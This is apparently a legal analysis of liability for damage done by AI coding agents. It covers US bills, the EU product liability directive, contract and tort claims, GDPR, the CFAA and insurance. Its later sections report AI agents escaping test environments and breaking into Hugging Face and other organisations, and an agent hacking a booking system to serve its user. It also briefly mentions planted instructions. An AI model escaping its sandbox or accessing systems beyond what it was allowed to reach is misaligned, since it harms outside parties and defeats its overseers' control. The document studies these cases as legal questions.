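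However, a company might be unable to use these rights. The bill defines a claimant as any person, including a corporation, and its headings refer to harm to businesses. But section 301, which creates the right to sue, lists only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general. A sole trader could probably sue under it, while an incorporated business would have to persuade a court that Congress meant to include companies. The omission may reflect a focus on harm to children. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* includes support from Fairplay for Kids, which wants families to be able to hold AI companies accountable for such harm.

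The bill would apply to lawsuits filed after it became law, even over earlier harm, so it could cover the 2026 deletions. Its prospects look poor. The senators introduced it on 29 September 2025 and it went to the Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. In late August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed it as merely introduced. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first. Even so, at the end of September 2026, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI, citing attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

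State legislatures have done less to change product liability itself. California bars defendants from using an AI's autonomy as a defence, but leaves open whether software is a product. Frankfurt Kurnit expect other states to adopt similar laws. A 2025 Rhode Island bill, S 358, would have made developers of certain AI models strictly liable for some injuries to non-users, but it did not pass that year. It would not have covered a business harmed by its own coding agent, because the business would have been a user.

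## What does the EU's new product liability law cover?

From 9 December 2026, the European Union's product liability law treats software as a product and the deletion of data as damage, two points that American courts have left open. But only individuals can claim, and only for data they do not use for work, so the business in the invented case would recover none of its $200,000.

The EU's new product liability law, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, replaces a directive from 1985. A directive takes effect mainly through the national laws that member states pass to carry it out, a process called transposition. Liability is strict under the official text, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), but the claimant must still prove a defect that caused damage.

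### When and where the new rules apply

The directive covers products that companies place on the EU market or put into service after 8 December 2026, regardless of when the deletion happens. The original wording was "after 9 December", which would have left a product launched on that day under neither directive, because the 1985 rules cover only products marketed before 9 December. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed that gap in May. The deletions described earlier all involved products already on sale, so their victims cannot use the new rules.

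Coding agents change constantly, and Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out that a later modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules. The modification must be substantial. Where product safety law sets no test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also makes the product more hazardous or hazardous in a new way. A vendor that switches to a model with a worse record of accidental deletion meets the second condition, but it could argue that its risk assessment foresaw new models. The claimant would have an easier case against the provider of a model first released after 8 December, because that model is arguably a new product.

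Many countries are late in writing the directive into national law. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public progress. Germany passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Austria's justice ministry had finished consulting on a draft by mid-November, but as of 4 December the government had not put a bill before parliament.

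In a country that misses the deadline, a victim cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, because the EU's Court of Justice held in *Marshall* (1986) that a directive alone imposes no duties on private parties. National judges must interpret their existing law to match the directive as far as the wording allows, but the wording may be too narrow. Austria's 1988 act, for example, defines a product as a movable physical thing, which is hard to apply to an agent that runs in the cloud. The victim could instead sue the state for failing to transpose the directive, under the rule in *Francovich* (1991), but few people would do that over a small loss such as a folder of photographs.

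### Who can claim, and for what

The right to compensation belongs to individuals, not companies. An insurer that has paid a victim can take over the claim, and an association can sue on behalf of several victims if national law allows it.

Under the EU's new product liability law, software is a product whether it runs on the user's own machine or over the internet, and whether or not the user pays for it. Information and "the mere source code of software" are not products. The law covers software partly because it can cause damage when it runs, as a delete command does. This weakens the argument a vendor might make that an agent's output is only text and so falls under the exception.

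The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes a coding agent in a public repository is therefore not liable under the directive, but a company that builds the hobbyist's code into a paid product is liable for defects in that code. Suppliers lose the exemption if they charge for the software, or if they collect personal data for anything beyond improving its security, compatibility or interoperability. Januschewsky, a software developer, suspects that a free tool on a company's website counts as commercial.

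The rules on damage are stricter for data than for physical property. An individual can claim for property unless they use it only for work, but any professional use of data rules out a claim, even if they also use the data privately. Lawmakers said this was to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. If a defective product burned a laptop used for both work and leisure, the owner could claim for the laptop but not for the client files on it.

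The owner might try to avoid this exclusion by arguing that deleting data damages the disk, an argument a German court accepted in 1995. That argument should fail under the directive, which lists data loss as a separate kind of damage. The exclusion would also mean very little if every deletion counted as disk damage.

The directive does not cover purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) says that companies selling AI agents under their own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. If an agent buys the wrong shares with its user's savings, for example, the directive does not cover the loss. But when there is damage that the directive covers, the victim can recover all the resulting material losses.

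### Who is liable

The tool vendor is liable as the manufacturer because it developed the software or put its name on it. The model provider is liable as a component maker if the model made the tool defective and the vendor integrated the model or agreed to its integration. The provider is not liable if it proves that the defect, such as a missing confirmation prompt, came from the tool's design.

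Liability is less clear when users connect one company's tool to their own account with a separate model provider. The tool's vendor does not consent to a component merely by making the connection technically possible, so it could deny responsibility for the model. The victim would then have to sue the model provider as the manufacturer of a separate product.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, the victim can sue the company that stored and dispatched the product. A distributor is also liable if it cannot name a responsible EU company or its own supplier within a month of being asked. These rules suit physical goods better than software, because an American vendor that sells subscriptions through its own website needs no importer or warehouse. A European user may therefore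 have only the American company to sue. EU law generally lets consumers use their home courts to sue a foreign business that sells to their country, but they might need an American court to collect the money.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others is also liable as a manufacturer. A consultancy that removed an agent's approval prompts and sold the result would be liable as a manufacturer unless it proved that the defect was in a part it had not affected. A user who switches on full access would not be liable as a manufacturer, because the vendor built that setting and the user does not supply the agent to anyone else.

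Where several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can collect the full amount from any of them.

### Proving the defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Unlike in Texas, the claimant doesn't have to propose a safer alternative design. Courts must take account of reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some careless use, and a warning cannot by itself make a defective product safe. The lawmakers also expect a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour to remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. A vendor would therefore gain little by showing that nobody could have predicted the command. But a later improvement doesn't by itself prove that the earlier version was defective, so the check that OpenAI reportedly added to Codex would not be enough to prove a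 case like Shumer's.

Once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present that evidence in an understandable form, which may mean compiling new documents. If a coding agent deleted data, the claimant would want the session logs, the model's written reasoning and the vendor's tests for accidental data loss. The vendor could also ask for the user's settings and instructions. The law firm Reed Smith expects a marked change in countries where courts have traditionally ordered little disclosure.

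The directive also requires courts to presume some facts unless the defendant disproves them:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose evidence as required | A defect |
| The product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | A defect |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | A causal link |
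| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever of them is likely |

The lawmakers' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. An agent that deletes photographs when asked to rename them comes close. If the user had asked it to remove duplicates, the malfunction would be less obvious, and the claimant might need the last presumption in the table. To use it, the claimant would have to show that a defect was likely, but would not have to explain how the model works. Reed Smith notes that draft laws in Finland and Sweden set a lower bar for how difficult proof must be before this presumption applies, which may conflict with the directive's ban on different national standards.

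### Updates, carelessness and contract terms

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. That defence does not cover defects in software the manufacturer still controls. A vendor has that control if it can send out updates or replace the model on a remote server. It is therefore liable if an update makes the agent misread a home directory. It is also liable if it fails to provide an update needed for safety, but not if it provided the update and the user did not install it.

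A manufacturer has another defence if the most advanced knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect. This might work for a fault that no testing could have found, but would hardly work for a general tendency to destroy data, which OpenAI measured and published. Germany is keeping the defence, while Finland will continue to exclude it.

The court may reduce or refuse the award if the victim's own fault contributed to the damage. Giving the agent full access or ignoring an update could count as fault. As in negligence, a reduction seems more likely than a refusal. An outsider's conduct does not reduce the vendor's liability to the victim. If an attacker planted instructions in a file and a defective agent followed them, the vendor would still owe the full amount.

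No contract term can exclude or limit this liability to the victim, so Anysphere's $100 minimum cap and Anthropic's exclusion of all damages would have no effect on a claim under the directive. Under the EU's Rome II regulation, which decides whose law governs claims outside contract, a consumer can choose the governing law only after the damage has occurred. A vendor therefore could not rely on a consumer's earlier agreement to Texas law. If the consumer makes no choice after the damage, the law of the victim's home country usually applies if the product was on sale there.

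### Three deletions compared

If the business in the invented case is a company, it cannot claim under the directive. If it is a sole trader, its owner is a natural person, but the claim still fails because the database is professional data. The directive also excludes the missed revenue and the debts to customers, because they follow from damage it doesn't cover.

A private person is much better placed. Suppose a retired teacher asks an agent to sort a folder of family photographs, and it deletes them. Welingelichte Kringen's *Wist een software-update je foto's?* (2026) uses a similar example to explain that a victim can now claim for lost private data, including the cost of recovering it. The €500 threshold that used to apply to property damage has also gone, so small claims are possible. The amount depends largely on whether a copy survives:

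| What happens to the photographs | Likely compensation |
|---|---|
| The teacher downloads a complete backup at no cost | Nothing |
| The backup company charges €60 to return them | €60 |
| A specialist recovers them all for €900 | €900 |
| The same, but the court finds the teacher 25 percent at fault | €675 |
| Nobody can recover them | Any reasonable cost of trying, plus whatever national law allows for the loss |

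The teacher also recovers nothing if the vendor or host restores the data for free, as Railway did for PocketOS. The last row is the hardest on the victim, because family photographs have almost no market value and the directive leaves compensation for distress to national law. German law generally compensates distress only in cases such as physical injury, while French law does so more freely. A German who permanently lost every photograph might therefore receive less than one who paid to recover them all.

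The third case is a self-employed translator whose agent deletes a home directory containing 400 gigabytes of family videos and 200 gigabytes of client work and tax records. A specialist charges €1,200 to restore everything, but in the meantime the translator misses a deadline and loses a €3,000 contract. The directive does not cover the lost contract because it results from losing professional data. It also does not cover an address book that lists both friends and clients.

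Whether the translator can claim for the videos depends on what counts as one set of data. The directive takes its definition of data from another EU law, which covers individual digital records and "any compilation" of them. The vendor could argue that the home directory is a single compilation used partly for work, so nothing in it qualifies. The translator would ask the court to consider each file separately. The translator's reading seems better, because otherwise a single invoice in the directory could prevent a claim for all the family videos.

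The court would then have to divide the specialist's bill. Private files make up two thirds of the data by volume, so dividing the bill that way gives €800. But if the specialist would have charged €1,200 for the videos alone, the translator could ask for the whole sum. The directive leaves such calculations to national law.

### What remains for businesses

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have let businesses as well as individuals bring claims based on fault. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this has left. Lawmakers are divided over whether to bring such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen's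 centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The withdrawn proposal would have helped the invented business less than its name suggests. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about "high-risk" AI systems, but that category covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring and probably not ordinary coding agents. Courts could also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output, but for systems that weren't high-risk, they could do so only if they found the link excessively difficult to prove. The business would still have had to prove fault, and national law would still have decided whether it could be compensated for lost data and revenue.

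The 2024 directive leaves intact claims under national contract and fault law, which vary widely between countries. In Germany, a business whose data sat on a host's disks has a weak tort claim. French law is more generous because article 1240 of the Civil Code requires anyone whose fault causes damage to repair it, even if the loss is purely financial. A French business normally has to sue its own vendor in contract, but it could use article 1240 against a model provider with which it has no contract. Its best argument would be that the provider tested or released the model carelessly. If it relied instead on the provider's breach of the vendor's contract, the provider could invoke the liability cap in that contract, under a 2024 Court of Cassation ruling.

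A member state might also choose to extend strict liability to cover damage to business property. In *Moteurs Leroy Somer* (2009), a generator caught fire at a hospital in Lyon, and the Court of Justice held that the 1985 directive did not prevent France from applying strict liability to damage to property intended for professional use. The new directive bars member states from setting different levels of protection for "consumers and other natural persons", which arguably leaves them free to decide how to protect companies. France had not published a draft law by late summer, so it was not yet clear whether French law would cover business data.

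### How the United Kingdom compares

The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the 1985 directive, still defines a product as goods or electricity, which probably excludes software that a user downloads. It covers property damage only if the damage exceeds £275, the property is of a kind ordinarily intended for private use, and the victim intended to use it mainly for private purposes. It doesn't mention data. The teacher would probably have no claim under this Act, but could have one under the Consumer Rights Act 2015 against the company that sold the agent.

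The Law Commission began reviewing the 1987 act in 2025, and the act's treatment of software and AI is one of the main subjects. Any change would need legislation. Northern Ireland, however, must implement the new EU directive by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*. A family in Belfast could then have a strict liability claim for deleted photographs that a family in Liverpool would not have.

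## Who answers to clients, customers and strangers whose systems are damaged?

A business that runs a coding agent can be sued for damage the agent does to others, as well as suffer damage itself. The agent may delete a client's database, destroy records that the business's customers depend on, or damage a stranger's system. Clients and customers can usually sue under a contract, but strangers have no contract, and most laws against computer intrusion require proof that a person meant to gain access.

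### Clients and employers

Suppose the business in the invented case pays a freelancer $3,000 to repair its login page, and the freelancer's agent deletes the live database. The business can sue the freelancer for breach of contract. The use of an agent makes little difference, because a contractor who delegates a job remains responsible for it, as a builder does for a subcontractor's work.

How strict a freelancer's duty is depends on what the contract promises. A freelancer who promised to return a working site with its records intact has broken the contract if the records are lost, however careful the work was. If the contract promises no particular result, the law generally implies a duty of reasonable care. In the UK, section 13 of the Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982 implies that duty for anyone who provides a service in the course of a business. Under that duty, the freelancer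 could defend the claim by showing that they used the agent carefully, which would be difficult if they had let it run unattended with access to the live database.

The client may have been careless too, perhaps by handing over an account-wide token. American courts generally don't reduce contract damages for the client's carelessness, although they won't compensate losses the client could reasonably have avoided after the breach. English courts can reduce the damages if the freelancer broke a duty of care that would have existed in tort even without the contract.

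Without a liability cap, the freelancer could owe $200,000 on a $3,000 job and recover at most $480 from the tool vendor. Working through a limited company normally protects the freelancer's savings from the contract claim, but not from a claim that the freelancer personally committed a tort. If the company has no money, the client therefore has a strong reason to look for a tort claim against the freelancer.

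Malpractice claims hold doctors and lawyers to the standards of their profession and in many states avoid the economic loss rule, but American courts have mostly refused to recognise "computer malpractice". In *Chatlos* (1979), a dispute over a failed computer system, the trial judge rejected the idea, reasoning that an activity doesn't deserve greater liability merely because it is technically complex and important to business. Later courts have added that programmers need no licence and have no common professional standards. *Diversified Graphics v. Groves* (1989) is an exception. A federal appeals court held the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney to a professional standard when it helped a client obtain a computer system, but the accounting profession had published standards for such consulting. English courts have less need of a separate tort, because they often recognise that a professional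 owes a client a duty of care alongside the contract.

An employee who runs the agent is in a safer position than a freelancer. The employer made the contract with the client, so the employer must pay for the breach. It is also liable for torts that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it had banned coding agents. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus driver blocked a rival's bus against company orders, and the company still had to pay because the driver had been doing his job, though badly. The same reasoning covers an employee who uses a banned agent to repair a database. The employer would not be liable for the tort of an employee who used an agent to wipe a client's data out of spite. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket Morrisons was not liable for an employee with a grudge who had published colleagues' payroll data.

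An employer's right to recover the money from a careless employee varies by country. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), the House of Lords made a lorry driver reimburse his employer for the cost of an accident, but insurers later agreed not to use the ruling except in cases such as wilful misconduct. American employers have a similar right in many states but seldom use it, because few employees could pay. In California, however, section 2802 of the Labor Code requires employers to cover losses that employees incur as a direct result of doing their jobs, and the state's wage rules bar deductions from pay for ordinary carelessness.

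German labour courts divide the loss between employer and employee by degree of fault. The employee pays nothing for slight negligence, a share for ordinary negligence, and usually everything for gross negligence, though courts can reduce a sum that is far out of proportion to the employee's pay. An employee who left the agent in the mode the employer had approved would probably owe nothing, while one who switched off every check on a live system against instructions could owe a great deal.

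### The developer's own customers

The car rental firms that relied on PocketOS were also small businesses. According to Crane, some had subscribed for five years and could not operate without the software, while others had joined less than 90 days earlier. Before Railway recovered the data, he expected that reconciling the payment records with the restored accounts would take weeks.

A rental firm could sue PocketOS for breach of contract if PocketOS had promised to store the firm's bookings or had failed to run the service with reasonable care. The firm could claim the fees it paid while it had no working account, the cost of rebuilding its bookings and the profit on lost rentals. PocketOS could hardly rely on a clause excusing events beyond its control, because it had chosen to run the agent and had created the token.

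The rental firms would also find it easier than PocketOS to meet the *Hadley v Baxendale* test for lost profit, which depends on what the defendant had reason to know. PocketOS sells to rental firms and knows that they can lose rentals when bookings are missing. Cursor sells the same subscription to everyone, so it has less reason to foresee that loss. A court could therefore hold PocketOS liable for a lost rental but find the same loss too remote in a claim by PocketOS against Cursor.

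A driver who arrived to collect a car had a contract with the rental firm, and probably none with PocketOS. If the firm had no car left, it might owe the driver a refund and the extra cost of hiring one elsewhere. The firm could then try to recover that money from PocketOS, which could in turn pursue Cursor or Railway. A liability cap in any of these contracts can limit how much is recovered.

The developer can write a cap of its own. Suppose the $90,000 that the invented business owes is split equally among 300 customers, so that each has lost $300. Even if the vendor pays the full $480 and all of it goes towards these claims, the business bears nearly the whole cost:

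| Business's cap per customer | Owed to all customers | Recovered from the vendor | Left with the business |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | $90,000 | $480 | $89,520 |
| $100 | $30,000 | $480 | $29,520 |
| $1.60 | $480 | $480 | $0 |

A business cannot realistically close the gap this way. Few customers would accept a cap of $1.60, and a New York court would probably call it nominal and refuse to apply it if the business had been grossly negligent. Even with a reasonable cap, the business may choose to pay customers more than the cap to keep them. The vendor could then refuse to reimburse the excess, because the business had no legal duty to pay it.

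### When the lost records are about people

A developer with European customers may also have to report the deletion. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a personal data breach includes the accidental destruction or loss of personal data, so a deletion can be a breach even if nobody stole or read the data. The UK GDPR uses the same definition.

If PocketOS had served rental firms in Europe, each firm would normally have been the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data, and PocketOS the "processor", which handles the data for the firm. A processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. The controller must notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected. Losing medical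 records could easily create enough risk to require notifying the regulator, while losing a booking for a holiday car may not.

PocketOS was without its data for about three days, so rental firms that learned of the deletion immediately would have had to decide whether to notify before they knew that Railway could recover the data. A temporary loss of access can also be a breach, and the controller must record it even if no notification is due. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline for notification to 96 hours and requiring it only when the risk is high.

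Failing to notify, or to secure the data properly, can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The regulation's security duties include being able to restore data promptly after an incident, so lacking a usable backup could itself be a violation. People whose data a company has lost can claim compensation for financial loss and distress caused by a violation, if they prove that they suffered it. The company escapes liability only by proving that it was not in any way responsible. A liability cap in the contract between the rental firm and PocketOS would not bind the drivers.

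Most American states define a breach more narrowly. California's notification law, for instance, applies when someone acquires personal data without authorisation, so a deletion alone would not normally trigger it.

### What can a stranger sue for?

An agent can reach an outsider's system if it finds a working credential for it or sends a command to the wrong address. The outsider can sue in negligence, subject to the economic loss rule, and may also have a claim based on the intrusion itself.

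Trespass to chattels is the tort of intentionally interfering with someone else's belongings. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee sent mass emails to thousands of Intel's staff, and the California Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim because the emails had neither damaged its computers nor impaired their operation. An agent that deletes a stranger's database does impair the system, so the stranger could prove harm. Intent is harder to prove. The defendant must have intended the contact with the property, though not the damage. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a court barred a company from using a program to search eBay's site, but that company had aimed the program at eBay and continued after eBay objected. A developer whose agent reaches a stranger's server while fixing a login page has not targeted that server or ignored an objection from its owner.

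State computer crime laws raise the same difficulty. Section 502 of California's Penal Code lets the owner of a computer or its data sue someone who "knowingly" accesses it and deletes data without permission. An owner who wins can recover compensation and legal fees.

The main federal statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a criminal law that also allows civil suits. It helps a stranger because it defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, which plainly covers deletion. The stranger normally needs at least $5,000 of loss within a year, and loss includes the cost of investigating, the cost of restoring data, and revenue and other sums lost because service was interrupted. If the database in the invented case had belonged to a stranger, most or all of the $200,000 could qualify as loss, and the stranger would not have to show that data is property.

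The stranger must still prove intent. One part of the Act covers a person who knowingly sends a command and intends it to cause damage. Another covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), by three lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, argues that a company could meet the recklessness test if it deliberately disables safeguards while leaving a capable model some connection to the internet. The stranger would still have to prove that the company intended the access, because recklessness is enough only for the damage.

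Cohen and colleagues cite two cases in support of liability. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-replicating program spread through university, government and military computers and caused damage without further direction. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a federal court in Georgia found that a car owner had adequately alleged intent after a remote software update caused unintended damage. But both defendants chose to send code to other people's machines. A developer who doesn't know that an agent has left the developer's own system hasn't made that choice, but that changes if the developer notices and lets the agent continue.

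Since 2001 the Act has also barred civil suits for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software, so a stranger cannot sue the tool vendor under it for failing to add a confirmation prompt. The stranger would have to bring that claim under state negligence or product liability law.

The Act also requires access to be unauthorised, which is disputed when a user invites an agent into an account. *AI Agents and the CFAA* (Kerr, 2026) framed the issue in Amazon's suit against Perplexity as whether an AI company commits a federal hacking crime by helping a willing customer when Amazon objects. On 5 August 2026 the appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on its CFAA claim, according to the Independent Tribune. The ruling undercuts the injunction Amazon won in March. It is less helpful to an operator whose agent enters a stranger's system, because no account holder there invited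 the agent.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack it. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and described about 17,000 actions, according to Cohen and colleagues. OpenAI publicly identified its own models as the source on 21 July. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the agents took cloud and other internal credentials, but that Hugging Face had seen no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. The known harm to Hugging Face was therefore that confidential information was exposed and the company had to respond, rather than that data was deleted en masse.

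Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident would make them read like an indictment with a confession attached. The substitution also shows the gap in the law, because an employee has intentions that a court can attribute to the employer. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, who said he would not look to the CFAA as it stands. Under the department's policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

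The legal news site Above the Law takes the opposite view, arguing that the models were plainly trying to enter Hugging Face's systems and that the Act requires purpose rather than malice. That fairly describes the models' behaviour, but a model cannot be a defendant, and a court would still need a reason to treat its purpose as OpenAI's. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that after several such incidents, a company can no longer say it did not know its agents might do this. That argument is more promising, but knowing that a break-in is possible falls short of intending one. Repeated incidents would count for more in a negligence claim, where foreseeability is enough.

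Mills's *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (2026) reports that no prosecutor had charged OpenAI by mid-October, and that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to "AI agent operators". British law may have a similar gap, because the Computer Misuse Act 1990 does not clearly make it an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real cyber harm. Mishcon de Reya asks whether it should be one in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*.

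Hugging Face is the obvious claimant but has not sued. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, filed the first suit over the break-in on 29 September 2026, in San Francisco Superior Court. LASST says that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). It is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a claimant rely on a defendant's violation of another statute, in this case section 502. It seeks an injunction against further unauthorised access but not damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

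LASST must prove two difficult points, that it suffered an injury of its own and that OpenAI knowingly caused the access. For the injury, it relies on the dozens of hours its staff diverted to briefing regulators and the public. That could suffice, because the California Supreme Court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that diverted staff time can support such a suit. For knowledge, it cites California's ban on the defence that an AI acted autonomously, but the ban does not establish that OpenAI acted knowingly.

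### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in the same court on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, neither of which requires proof that OpenAI intended a break-in.

Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by saying it tested its models under strict control while it was missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

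A public nuisance is a condition that harms or threatens the public at large. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld an order making paint companies pay to remove lead hazards from homes, because they had promoted lead paint for indoor use while knowing its dangers. Bonta similarly alleges that OpenAI knowingly created a hazard. OpenAI could respond that lead paint was in thousands of homes, whereas Hugging Face was a single company. In the complaint, Bonta tries to answer that objection by describing other intrusions, including into foreign government databases that held health information, and by arguing that any computer connected to the internet is at risk.

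California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). It also seeks civil penalties, which can reach $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law. The maximum would be $200,000 if a court counted only 80 losses of control as violations, but it could be far higher if the court counted every customer whom OpenAI's safety statements misled. None of this would directly compensate Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim.

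OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions or goals. Pointing to other labs is a weak defence to a negligence claim, since a whole industry can be careless, but it might help OpenAI argue that its testing was not unfair by the standards of the time. The later improvements matter mainly to whether a court still needs to issue an injunction.

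### When no user stands in between

The position is different when a user sets the goal, as an Australian case shows. A man asked an AI agent to get him a place in a full fitness class. According to Axios, the agent allegedly broke into the studio's booking system and gave him another person's place. The studio could blame the user for giving the agent access and failing to supervise it, but he could answer that he had asked only for a place. The agent's supplier could then point to the user's instructions and settings. Lior told Axios that the leading AI labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies that host or deploy models may share it when their choices contribute to the harm.

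In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI made the models, set the task and chose the safeguards. It cannot blame a customer for enabling full access, and there is no user whose subscription terms require them to indemnify it. Even if the victim were an OpenAI customer for other purposes, a liability cap written for product use would be hard to apply to an attack that came from OpenAI's own research. OpenAI also holds most of the records of what its agents did, so it would have to produce many of them in a lawsuit.

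A central dispute in such a case would be whether the CFAA's bar on negligent design claims applies. The provider would argue that the complaint is about a badly designed model or test environment and is therefore barred, while the victim would argue that it is about how the provider ran the test. The victim's description seems closer to the facts, but the victim would still have to prove intentional access.

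A claim over Anthropic's incidents would test how much the provider's state of mind matters. At the end of July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the real systems of three outside organisations during security tests, and its September assessment covered a fourth. Cohen and colleagues report that Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration that had left some test environments connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told the models they had no access. Failing to check a connection is a typical allegation of negligence. It looks less reckless than deciding to test with reduced safeguards, unless someone at the company had noticed the connection and ignored it. Two of the first three organisations hadn't detected the intrusion, so without Anthropic's disclosure they might never have known they had a claim.

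Suppose a model provider's own test agent had deleted the database in the invented case. The business bore 40 percent of the blame in the earlier version, partly because of the access it gave its own agent. Here, only the missing backup would clearly count against it. A jury might assign 10 percent to the business, 20 percent to the host that deleted the volume immediately, and 70 percent to the provider. If the business overcame the economic loss rule, it would be entitled to $180,000 instead of $120,000, and the provider's share would be $140,000.

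## Does insurance cover the loss?

The business in the invented case could recover more from its own insurer than from any of the companies involved. An insurer pays when an event covered by the policy happens, so the vendor's $480 cap does not limit the payment. The business's own carelessness would reduce a negligence award by 40 percent, but it generally doesn't reduce an insurance payment. However, many policies cover events such as fire or hacking, not mistakes made by an authorised program.

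| Policy | Usual trigger | Does an agent's mistake count if there was no attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | A security breach; in broader policies, also a system failure or human error | Only under the broader policies |
| Professional liability | A client's claim over faulty work | Usually, unless the policy excludes AI |
| General liability | An outsider's claim for injury or damage to tangible property | Not if the only harm is lost data |
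| Commercial property | Physical loss or damage, such as a fire | Rarely |
| The vendor's technology liability | A customer's claim against the vendor | Usually, but the insurer pays only what the vendor owes |

### Cyber policies

Hiscox's *Cyber Coverage Part* (2019), a sample policy, pays for lost income and data recovery only after a data breach, a security failure or an extortion threat. The business could argue that security failed because the agent used a token that nobody had given it for the task, as happened at PocketOS. The insurer would answer that the agent was the business's own tool and the token was valid. The claim would be much stronger if an attacker had planted the instructions that led to the deletion.

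Other policies cover losses even when there is no attacker. A form from Corvus Insurance covers the destruction of digital assets through "Administrative Error". It also covers income lost in an unplanned outage caused by such an error or by "Unintentional Damage or Destruction". Beazley (2021) covers income lost after either a security breach or a "system failure". A person chose the agent's settings and left the token within its reach, so the loss could count as an administrative error even if the insurer argues that only a person can make one. "Unintentional damage" fits an agent's mistake even more easily, and courts usually interpret ambiguous policy wording against the insurer.

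The Corvus form also covers outages at an outside service provider, but only if the provider suffered a breach or made an administrative error. Arguably, neither happens when a host carries out a valid delete request. The business would therefore have a stronger claim for a failure of its own system, if the policy's definition of that system includes a database on rented servers.

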